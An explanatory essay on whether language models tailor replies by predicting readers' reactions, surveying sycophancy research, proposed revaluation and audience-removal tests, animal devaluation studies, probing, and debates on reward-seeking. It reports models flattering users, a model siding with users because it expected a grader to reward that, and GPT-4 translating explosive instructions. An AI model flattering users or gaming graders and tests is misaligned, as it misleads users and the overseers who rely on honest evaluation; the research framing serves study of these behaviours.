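# Do Language Models Choose Their Words by Predicting the Reader's Reaction? Evidence from Sycophancy, Persuasion and Probing

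## What it means to choose words for their effect on a reader

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different replies to different people on the same matter. A user who states a mistaken belief may get agreement, and a user who mentions having written an essay may get a kinder review of it than someone else would. One explanation is that the model estimates how the person will react and picks its words accordingly. Another is that training has paired certain kinds of prompt with certain kinds of reply, and the model doesn't estimate anyone's reaction. Both can produce the same words, so telling them apart requires a careful look at how these systems work.

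### How a model produces a reply, and who receives it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. In a chat, the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies form one long text that the model extends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the text passes through layers of simple connected units that turn it into more and more abstract features. The numbers in those layers are the model's activations, and any information the model has about the reader would be there. Many recent models also produce intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The user has not yet reacted while the model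 is producing its reply, so the model could estimate that reaction only from the text so far and from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between units.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model's weights so that it gives high probability to existing text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the standard objective as maximising the sum, over every position t in a text, of log P(x_t | x_0, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at that position. This objective has no term for a reader. But Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the context, including beliefs and goals, and that these can shape what it generates. In a chat, the user writes part of the context and also reads the reply.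 Next-token prediction alone could therefore produce a reader model, meaning information inside a language model about its reader's traits, beliefs, wants or likely reactions.

In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the model learns to imitate good replies written by people or existing models, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces replies, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, to maximise the average score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a preference model, which developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people would prefer. For mathematics and code, an automated grader often checks the reply against a known answer. Scores can also come from users. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up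 and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, among other changes, to the training of an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. All these forms of reinforcement learning make high-scoring replies more likely regardless of the computation that produced them, so a model that predicted the rater's verdict would receive the same reward for praising a poem as a model that praised every poem.

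Any claim that a model writes for its reader has to specify which reader, because there are several kinds. The most obvious is the user who types the question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes users from operators, the businesses that build products on the model, and both from third parties, whose interests count but whose instructions carry no authority. During training, the readers are paid raters, preference models and graders rather than the people who will later use the model. In a persuasion experiment, the reader is the person whose opinion the model is supposed to change. One reply can also have two readers who judge it by conflicting standards, such as a user who hopes to hear that his answer is right and a grader that checks whether it is.

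Adapting to a reader is not a fault in itself. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and wellbeing, which they distinguish from "pleasing the user".

### What researchers call sycophancy

Much of the evidence on the question concerns sycophancy, a word that implies a motive in ordinary English. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace it to ancient Greece and note that the historical idea, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human who wants something. Experimenters can rarely observe intent, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that most recent AI research uses the word for a pattern in a model's outputs, without implying a motive.

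Factual sycophancy is the narrowest kind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines it as endorsing a claim because the user appears to support it, when the model would otherwise recognise the claim as false. For example, a model might answer Paris when asked neutrally for the capital of France, but agree with a user who thinks it is Nice. The paper also points out that the user is both the source of the claim and the audience for the answer. A model might give the claim too much weight as evidence without regard to whether agreeing will please the user.

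A model can be socially sycophantic without saying anything false. In *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. In one of their examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to hang bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. A human commenter on Reddit said it was, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up commendable. Across eight models, 76% of replies to open-ended requests for advice offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies, though the human replies don't establish how much comfort is right.

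Feedback sycophancy is overly positive judgement of work that the user wrote or likes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated the request with an added sentence such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", and had GPT-4 judge whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. The assistants commented more positively on the same text when users said they wrote or liked it, and less positively when users said they disliked it.

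Researchers also apply the label "sycophancy" to many other behaviours. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the reply favours the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (traits or emotions), and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers cover open agreement with a checkable error, and one covers tacit deference to the user's competence or status. The team also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, differences between the behaviours accounted for only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference through tone or avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral. Benchmark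 results also conflict. Google's Gemini is the most sycophantic model covered by SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark built by Cheng and colleagues.

There is little reason to expect a single mechanism behind all these behaviours. A model might yield to a user on a factual question because it treats the user's claim as evidence, and praise the user's poem for a different reason, so applying a result about one behaviour to another requires further argument.

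### Three candidate mechanisms

A learned association maps features of the context to a kind of reply, with no estimate of how the reader will react. For example, a model may give warm feedback on a poem the user wrote because users' own poems and warm feedback went together in training. The features can include details about the reader, such as that she is a beginner or sounds anxious, so finding a reader model in the activations does not by itself rule out association.

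A preference-based rule produces whatever reply a given party is believed to prefer, without predicting how that party would react to each possible reply. If the information changes from "wants encouragement" to "wants criticism", however it is worded, the reply changes to match. A waiter follows such a rule when he brings what the customer ordered without imagining how the customer would react to every other dish on the menu.

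Consultation of predicted effects means estimating how the reader would react to possible replies and choosing the reply by that estimate. Cognitive science has a precise version of this for people. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, took a mathematical account of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020 and fitted it to the choices of language models. A speaker has to comment on someone's cake, poem or talk, which the speaker privately rates from one to five stars. For each available remark u, the speaker works out what the listener would conclude from it, and the remark gets a total utility:

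U(u) = w_inf · U_inf(u) + w_soc · U_soc(u) + w_pre · U_pre(u)

The informational term, U_inf, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener would infer the true rating. The social term, U_soc, is the rating that the listener would infer on average, since people like to believe that their cake was rated highly. The presentational term, U_pre, measures how well the remark would convey that the speaker is aiming for a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights w set how much each term counts. The speaker picks a remark with probability proportional to exp(α · U(u)), so a larger α makes the speaker choose the remark with the highest utility more often. People who are trying to be both informative and kind tend to choose remarks such as "not amazing" for a one-star cake.

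Every term in the formula depends on what the listener would come to believe, which makes this a case of consultation. However, a good fit between the formula and a language model's choices would be weaker evidence of consultation than it seems, because the formula only describes which remarks are produced, and a rich enough set of associations could produce the same ones.

### A proud poet

Suppose a user pastes in a mediocre poem and says she is proud of it. The model can praise the poem or be frank about its weaknesses. The invented scores below show how much she would approve of each reply, from 0 to 10.

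| Situation | Approval of praise | Approval of frankness | Learned association | Preference-based rule | Consultation of predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is proud of the poem | 8 | 3 | Praise | Praise | Praise |
| She also wants frankness, and rewards it | 4 | 7 | Praise or frankness, depending on the cue | Frankness | Frankness |
| She wants frankness, but punishes it | 6 | 2 | Praise or frankness, depending on the cue | Frankness | Praise |

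When her pride is the only cue the model has, all three mechanisms produce praise. That is the case in Sharma and colleagues' poem experiment, so its result, though clear, is consistent with all three.

When she asks for frankness and means it, the preference-based rule and consultation both switch to frankness, while an association tied to her pride still produces praise. But an association tied to her request would also produce frankness, because requests for honest criticism are common in human writing and criticism usually follows them. A switch to frankness therefore rules out only the simplest association, the one between pride and praise.

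In the last situation she is just as sincere, and she keeps frank critiques and uses them to revise. But she feels stung when she reads one and gives it a low rating, and the conversation includes a record of her doing so. She therefore prefers frankness but reacts better to praise. The preference-based rule produces a frank reply, while consultation produces praise, because praise has a predicted rating of 6 and frankness has a predicted rating of 2. This is the only row in which the two mechanisms produce different replies. The example depends on her sincerity, because if the low ratings showed that she had wanted praise all along, a preference-based rule given that information would also produce praise.

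The contrast is clearer when the model is unsure how she will react. Let p be the probability, given the model's information, that she punishes frankness. The expected approval is then 7(1 − p) + 2p = 7 − 5p for frankness and 4(1 − p) + 6p = 4 + 2p for praise. Frankness has the higher expected approval as long as p is below 3/7, or about 43%. Consultation therefore predicts that the model will switch to praise once signs of her touchiness raise p above that level. Her preference stays the same throughout, so the preference-based rule predicts no switch at any value of p.

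Praise in the last row would still leave some doubt about whether the model consulted a prediction of the reader's reaction. Training may have included enough touchy authors to pair "has punished criticism before" with gentle replies, so a tester needs combinations that training is unlikely to have covered. A frank reply would not rule out such a prediction either. The model may have failed to infer the punishment, or it may have chosen its words for an effect other than approval. For example, a model that estimated how much each reply would improve her next draft might be frank in all three situations.

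### Why the difference matters

Approval and belief occur in the person who reads the reply, so a model that chooses words by estimating them depends on something beyond the text. A model that only continues the text plausibly depends on what tends to follow text of that kind. The two would behave differently if, for example, readers began to distrust open praise. Once it had information about the change, a model that selects for approval could switch to whatever works instead, perhaps leaving out a poem's worst fault, without being trained to do so. A model that had only learned to associate such requests with open praise would go on producing it. This second model's failures are easier to list in advance, which gives training on counterexamples a definite target. Penalizing one form of flattery in a model that selects for approval might only shift it to a form that the penalty misses.

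In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore meets the definition only when considered together with its design process. Kenton and colleagues take the same view of most systems produced by reinforcement learning. On that view, training can select replies for their effect on raters, who do tend to favour agreement, and still produce a model that consists only of associations. Evidence that approval drove the training therefore doesn't show how the finished model arrives at its words. A language model is harder to classify than a thermostat, though,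 because a user can describe changed consequences in the prompt, and the output may change even though the weights do not.

### When the predicted reaction is itself text

A reader's reaction is often itself text, which blurs the contrast between text and world. The user's next message after the reply about the poem might be a thank-you or a complaint about harshness, and pre-training teaches a model to predict such messages. The forum essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes thinking ahead from choosing outputs for their consequences. Predicting the next move in the record of a chess game may require working out how the opponent will answer, so pre-training rewards computation about the future. It does not reward outputs for their effects, because human-written training text already exists and the model's outputs cannot change it. The essay's term for this is "consequence-blind".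 The training text is only partly independent of model outputs when it comes from language models, and reinforcement learning removes the independence because the reward depends on the reply the model has just produced.

A forecast of the poet's next message could therefore affect the reply in two ways. The model may represent the exchange as heading for a quarrel and so produce the harsh comment that usually precedes one. Here the model is continuing the text, and the poet's displeasure does not count against the comment. Or the model may compare the message that would follow praise with the one that would follow frankness, and produce the reply that leads to the warmer message. This fits the definition of consultation, except that the model is consulting a piece of writing.

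Forecasting the poet's next message and forecasting her state of mind may take almost the same information. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats language models as predictors of what a "camera" on the world would show, and argues that what people write depends so strongly on their surroundings that predicting it well requires a model of the world behind the text. A good forecast of the poet's message would presumably draw on an estimate of her feelings. A model could still choose its words by either forecast, and the difference shows when what people write doesn't match what they think or feel. The poet may type a polite thank-you and then click thumbs-down, or close the window without a word. A man in a persuasion trial may write that he is unconvinced and change his vote a week later. A model that selects for the next message would produce the reply that gets the thank-you, whatever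 rating followed. An experiment that records only what people type could not be used to distinguish this model from one that selects for approval.

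## Tests that separate predicting a reaction from following a learned association

Any of the three mechanisms can produce praise for the proud poet's work, so a useful test must change something about the situation and check whether the reply changes. Writing the mechanisms as formulas shows what a test can change.

### Why the mechanisms agree on familiar readers

Let c be the context, meaning everything the model has read so far, y a possible reply, and r a possible reaction to it. P(r | c, y) is the model's estimate of the probability of that reaction, and V(r) is the weight that the reaction carries in the choice. A model that consults predicted effects produces

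y* = argmax_y Σ_r P(r | c, y) · V(r)

For each candidate reply, a model that predicts reactions multiplies the value of every reaction by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the reply with the highest total. In a real model, this total would be at most one part of a reply's score, because accuracy and fluency matter too. A learned association, y = f(c), maps the context c directly to the reply y without predicting a reaction. A preference-based rule, y = g(c, w), also uses w, the model's estimate of the kind of reply that some party prefers.

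Suppose the poet will either thank the model and leave her poem as it is, or complain and rewrite it. In this invented example, she thanks the model with probability 0.8 after praise and 0.3 after frankness. If thanks count for 1 and a rewrite for 0, these are also the expected scores, so the consulting model praises the poem. A model whose f pairs users' own poems with praise does the same.

If f(c) is the reply with the highest total for every context in training, the two models produce the same replies there, so scoring can't separate them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes this point about graders. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) makes a similar argument about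 animals. Evolution fits behaviour to natural conditions, so it looks rational there whatever produces it. Only situations where an animal's actions have unusual consequences can show whether it acts on beliefs and desires.

This distinction is harder to test in language models because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them. New information about a reader's reactions therefore reaches the model only through the context c, and a sufficiently detailed learned association f could also contain the right reply for that context. So behavioural tests can rule out only the associations that training was likely to produce.

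### One test for each part of the formula

Changing P means changing how the reader reacts to a given reply. Suppose the poet has come to distrust chatbots, so that praise now gets thanks with probability 0.2 and frankness gets thanks with probability 0.6. These probabilities are also the new totals, so a consulting model switches to frankness. In this kind of test, called a revaluation test, the experimenter changes what the model believes a reader rewards and checks whether its behaviour changes without new practice. To also distinguish consultation from a preference-based rule, the experimenter has to change the reader's reaction without changing the reader's preference, as with the poet who wants frankness but punishes it.

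Changing V means changing which reaction counts. A developer might tell the model that the aim is a better second draft, so that a rewrite counts for 1 and thanks for 0. With the original probabilities, praise then totals 0.2 and frankness 0.7. The wording of the instruction matters, because a preference-based rule can follow "Be frank with her", which names a kind of reply. If the instruction is "Get her to revise", which names only an outcome, the model needs either an estimate of what would make her revise or an existing association between revising and criticism.

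An audience-removal test keeps the prompt's content fixed but tells the model that the user will never see the answer. Her reaction then can't depend on the reply, so P(r | c, y) becomes P(r | c) and the sum is the same for every y. Other factors, such as accuracy, then determine the reply, and any tailoring that depended on her predicted reaction should disappear.

The last test gives the model a reader unlike any in its training data, such as a poet who takes every compliment as evidence that the speaker hasn't read the poem. A model that predicts her reaction can work out what would please her, while one that follows a learned association can only give the reply that suits the most similar reader from training.

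| Test | Learned association | Preference-based rule | Consultation of predicted effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change how the reader reacts (P) | No change, unless the prompt contains a familiar cue for another reply | Change only if the reader's preference has changed too | Change to the reply with the best predicted reaction |
| Change which reaction counts (V) | No change, unless the new aim is a familiar cue | Change if the instruction names a kind of reply, but not if it names only an outcome | Change to the reply most likely to bring about the outcome |
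| Remove the audience | No change, unless privacy is a familiar cue for candour | No change, because the reader's preference remains | Tailoring to the reader disappears |
| Present an unfamiliar reader | The reply that suits the most similar familiar reader | A suitable reply if the prompt reveals what she prefers | A suitable reply if the model can work out her reaction |

Failure in the last row is hard to interpret because the model's forecast may itself rest on an association. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper et al., 2026) distinguishes causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which maps cues about mental states to behaviour. In the classic test it uses as an example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. A person can predict that she will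 look in the basket by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief to her. A model could choose its replies using forecasts based on similar assumptions. It would then be predicting the reader's reaction, but would still fail with an unusual reader because its forecasts would be wrong. The paper's own game therefore varies the target's knowledge and values at random, so that no single pitch is likely to work on every target.

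### Rats, levers and sugar

Experimenters worked out much of this logic on rats. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first devaluation experiment of this kind, published by Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, some rats ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Back at the lever, the rats whose pellets had been paired with illness pressed less. No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from it that pressing now led to a food linked with illness. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they now knew about the pellets.

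*Investigating habits* describes sensitivity to devaluation as a feature of animals that have not trained far beyond learning the task. After extended training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit. Dickinson argued that the amount of training matters less than whether the animal still experiences a correlation between its behavior and what it gets. An animal that always presses at a steady rate no longer learns what happens when it presses at a different rate.

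Contingency degradation changes the link between action and outcome but not the outcome's value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the animal presses, and the animal presses less. The two procedures correspond to two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson set for goal-directed action, which *GOALIATH* summarises: the animal must know how its behaviour relates to the outcome, and it must want the outcome.

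Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe both tests mathematically. Devaluation changes a reward function R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. Contingency tests change a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the action leads to state s′. A system that computes values from these functions when it chooses adjusts to either change at once, while one that has stored only the long-run value of each state has to relearn from experience. The revaluation test for language models is named after devaluation but is arguably closer to a contingency test, since it changes which replies earn the reader's approval and not how much that approval is worth.

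The animal work also shows which controls a test needs. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice ate for 45 minutes before each of two tests. Before one test they ate the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever, and before the other they ate a different flavour. A full mouse might press less whatever it had eaten, so only the difference between the two tests counted as sensitivity to the outcome. The equivalent control for a language model is a matched prompt that replaces the detail about the reader with one that is equally long and emotional but irrelevant to her reaction.

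Learning that an outcome has changed doesn't always change the actions that lead to it. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to get a sucrose solution by performing two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one pairing of sucrose with illness, the rats performed the second action less the next day, but the first action declined only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again. The same rat could thus pass the devaluation test on one action and fail it on the other. A language model might likewise adapt its opening compliment to a reader's changed tastes but leave its verdict on the poem unchanged.

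Animals can also seem to adjust to the consequences of their actions without using any knowledge of them. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always come before food. When the experimenters arranged for pecking to cancel the food, the light no longer signalled food and the pecking died out. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking returned. A pigeon that understood the arrangement would have stayed away from the light. Similarly, if a model stops flattering people after corrective training, that does not show that it anticipates anyone's reaction.

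### Ward's definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) draws a related test from philosophy. It defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were the same outcome guaranteed under it. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

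The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂. Leaving out some notation, the condition is

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π]

where U is the agent's utility and E its expected value. A further condition requires Y to contain no more than is necessary, which keeps side effects such as Alice's car out. In the poet's case, praise has an expected value of 0.8. If her thanks came exactly as often after frankness as they do after praise, frankness would be worth 0.8 as well, so a consulting model praises the poem with the intention of getting her thanks. The guarantee resembles audience removal in that her reaction no longer depends on the reply. But she still reads the reply, so other reasons for suiting it to her remain.

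Researchers cannot observe a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its policy when that outcome was guaranteed whatever it did. They prove that this matches their utility-based definition if the agent maximises expected utility under every possible intervention and leaves its alternative policy only for a strict gain in utility. They argue that GPT-4 is close enough to such an agent for the behavioural definition to be useful.

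Their demonstrations are short exchanges with GPT-4. In one, a user said they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 urged them to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. That may be right, but a mention of an ambulance is also a familiar cue for first-aid advice, so a learned association would explain the change equally well. In another demonstration, the system prompt told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 tried to elicit "monkey" first. This is better evidence, because the change in P is arbitrary and training is unlikely to have covered it. However, the researchers had supplied the goal and asked for written reasoning, so the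 result doesn't show whether GPT-4 does the same without them, such as when someone shows it a poem.

Ward and colleagues also report a case that looks like a false positive. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name shifted the balance from helpfulness to harmlessness. In either case, the added sentence affected GPT-4's response in a way unrelated to guaranteeing the outcome, which is always a risk when an experimenter fixes an outcome by adding words to a prompt.

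### What an internal representation would have to do

Looking inside the model could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property in the model's activations. But finding a trait such as the user's pride doesn't distinguish prediction from association, because a learned association can also use that trait. A representation has to meet four conditions to count as evidence that the model consults a prediction of the reader's reaction.

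The representation has to encode the predicted reaction to a candidate reply, such as "she would be hurt by this criticism", and not just a trait of the reader. It also has to differ between candidates for the same reader, because a single estimate of her mood can't rank praise against frankness. It must be present before the model settles on a reply, which in a chat model may happen in the first few words or in an earlier chain of thought. A prediction that appears later may only reflect what the model has already written. Editing the representation also has to change the choice in the right direction. If researchers change only the predicted reaction to praise, from pleasure to annoyance, the model should become less likely to praise the poem.

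The last condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers often edit a model through activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering toward "this user is touchy" might produce gentler replies just because the model has learned to associate touchy people with gentleness. To isolate whether the model consults a forecast of the reader's reaction, an edit would have to change the forecast for one candidate reply without changing how the model represents the reader.

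Work on navigation suggests that the condition about timing can be met. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of open squares and walls. Probes recovered plans several steps long and a coarse map of the grid from the model's activations before it had reasoned about its next move. The map was encoded non-linearly, so a linear probe might have missed it, and could also miss a forecast of a reader's reaction. But a plan for one's own moves is simpler than predictions about how another person will respond to sentences not yet written.

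### Forecasts that turn into habits

One objection to this framework is that training can turn forecasts into fast habits. Suppose a model at first works out that people like praise for their own poems, praises them and earns reward. Further training may strengthen a direct association between a user's own poem and praise until the forecast no longer affects the response. The finished model would fail a revaluation test, even though forecasting shaped its behaviour. Replay, as described by Russek and colleagues, can also blur this distinction. A system can replay stored experience between decisions and update its stored values, so that it later acts almost as if it were planning on the spot. By analogy, a company that retrains its model every few months on new ratings could keep up with its users' changing tastes without any version of the model predicting a reaction.

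The objection is sound about where a reply came from, but the tests concern what the model does when it replies. A compressed forecast counts as an association because the model keeps giving the old reply when readers change, until somebody retrains it. If Dickinson's account applies to language models, such habits should form most easily when training rewards one kind of reply almost without exception, and least easily when it includes readers who reward different things. That is still a conjecture, and habits are hard to produce on demand even in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce them by extended practice, and Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that a contingency test didn't reveal them either.

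There are intermediate forms between habit and planning, so the difference may be one of degree. Russek and colleagues study one such form, the successor representation, which stores predictions about which states will follow and combines them with current rewards at the moment of choice. It adjusts when rewards change but fails many tests in which the links between actions and outcomes change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experimental design that can test for this pattern in people. Participants learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences from the second stimulus onward, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped, and finally choose between the two starting points. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people have difficulty with swapped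 links, and quotes a description of this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

A language model could similarly store typical reactions to different kinds of reply. Such a model would pass a test that changes V and fail one that changes P, so reporting which tests a model passes is more informative than classifying it as planning or habitual.

### What a passed or failed test leaves open

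A model may fail a test because it cannot predict the reaction, rather than because it ignores reactions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem by measuring a model's ability on subtasks and then how much of that ability it uses in the full task. An experimenter could separately ask the model how the poet would react to each reply. If the model correctly predicts that she would punish frankness, but is still frank when only her approval counts, lack of skill is no longer a good explanation.

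A null result may also mean that the manipulation didn't change what it was meant to change. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats working for sucrose solution. Making the rats thirsty instead of hungry changes how they work for it only if they have already tasted it while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal. A null result therefore needs positive controls, meaning changes known to affect behaviour in the same set-up.

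In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which winning would bring about either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Appealing to the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave 61.2%, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. The result counts against the idea that a model's stated choices reveal a general V that governs its writing, but it doesn't exclude a narrower V based on the reader's approval.

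Passing a test doesn't always show that a model is predicting a reaction. Unless the test separates preference from reaction, a preference-based rule could explain the result. A familiar cue can also trigger an association when the experimenter meant to change a consequence. Arghal and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the locked door from a grid game but left the key. The model picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Keys usually matter in such games, and the model apparently still followed that association after the door was gone.

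A capable model may also recognise the test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model faced with a conflict between users and a grader sided with the users because it expected graders to reward doing so. The test would have scored it as indifferent to graders even though it was trying to satisfy one. Partly for this reason, the researchers changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

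### Turner's argument about reward

The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that even if reinforcement learning rewards a model for winning readers' approval, it doesn't follow that the model pursues approval. If he is right, reasoning from training alone can't replace tests. As Højmark and colleagues put his point, a model can reliably take high-reward actions without representing reward at all. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin while its computations concern rubbish and bins, training strengthens those computations. It strengthens a computation about reward only if that computation already existed and contributed to the action. Turner also objected that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that most people organise their lives around maximising genetic fitness, since evolution selected humans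 for it.

Critics replied that Turner's argument covers only some systems. He was writing about algorithms that adjust a policy directly, but a program that searches possible futures for the highest reward does have reward as its target. Language models also learn about raters, graders and rewards in pre-training, so thoughts about what a grader wants can be present early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them. Turner later accepted this and now considers the pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. Højmark and colleagues give a further reason to expect it, which is that working out what the grader wants is a single strategy that earns reward in many environments, while a habit learned in one may be useless in the next.

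The replies show that training could produce a model that uses predictions of its reader's reaction, but they don't refute Turner's main point that selection by reward doesn't guarantee this. His argument also concerns the reward signal itself, and a model could care about a user's thanks without caring about its training score. Turner proposes identifying a reward optimiser by its behaviour. It would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This test separates reward from task completion, which nearly always occur together in training, just as the devaluation experiments separated pressing a lever from wanting the sugar.

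## What training on human approval rewards and produces

Studies of training can show that people's reactions determined which replies a model learned to give, but few also test whether the trained model predicts those reactions when it replies.

### Sycophancy before preference training

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) gave an early demonstration of sycophancy. In its tests, a user gave a short biography that revealed his views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked a multiple-choice question on that subject. Larger models picked the user's answer more often. The amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, and even models with none showed the pattern. Perez and colleagues thought pre-training text might explain this, since people on sites such as Reddit often talk to others who share their views. If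 so, the models learned to agree with users from patterns in that text rather than from human approval of their replies.

Tests on OpenAI's models gave different results. On the questions about language research, OpenAI's davinci base model favoured the user's answer about 54% of the time and the base version of GPT-4 about 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models agreed with the user much more often. Differences in training text and prompt format may explain the discrepancy, because a base model continues whatever kind of conversation it seems to be in, and people argue more on some websites than on others.

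Fine-tuning can increase agreement with users even when no one rates the replies. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) compared Google's PaLM-8B with Flan-PaLM-8B, a version fine-tuned on examples of following instructions. Flan-PaLM repeated the user's opinion 26% more often. Further training on examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion reduced the effect.

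The dispute over base models may partly come from treating two behaviours as one. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites recent findings that deference to an answer suggested in the prompt appears within the first few billion tokens of pre-training in OLMo-2, an open model. It also cites findings that abandoning a correct answer after a challenge that gives no reason is largely absent from base models and present after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Human approval is therefore a more plausible cause of giving in to a challenge than of deferring to a suggested answer. But post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that in several model families the fine-tuning examples already lean towards sycophancy, as measured along a direction in the models' activations.

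### What raters prefer

Sharma and colleagues studied what human raters reward by analysing 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. For each pair, a person had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the two replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well they matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped, though no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

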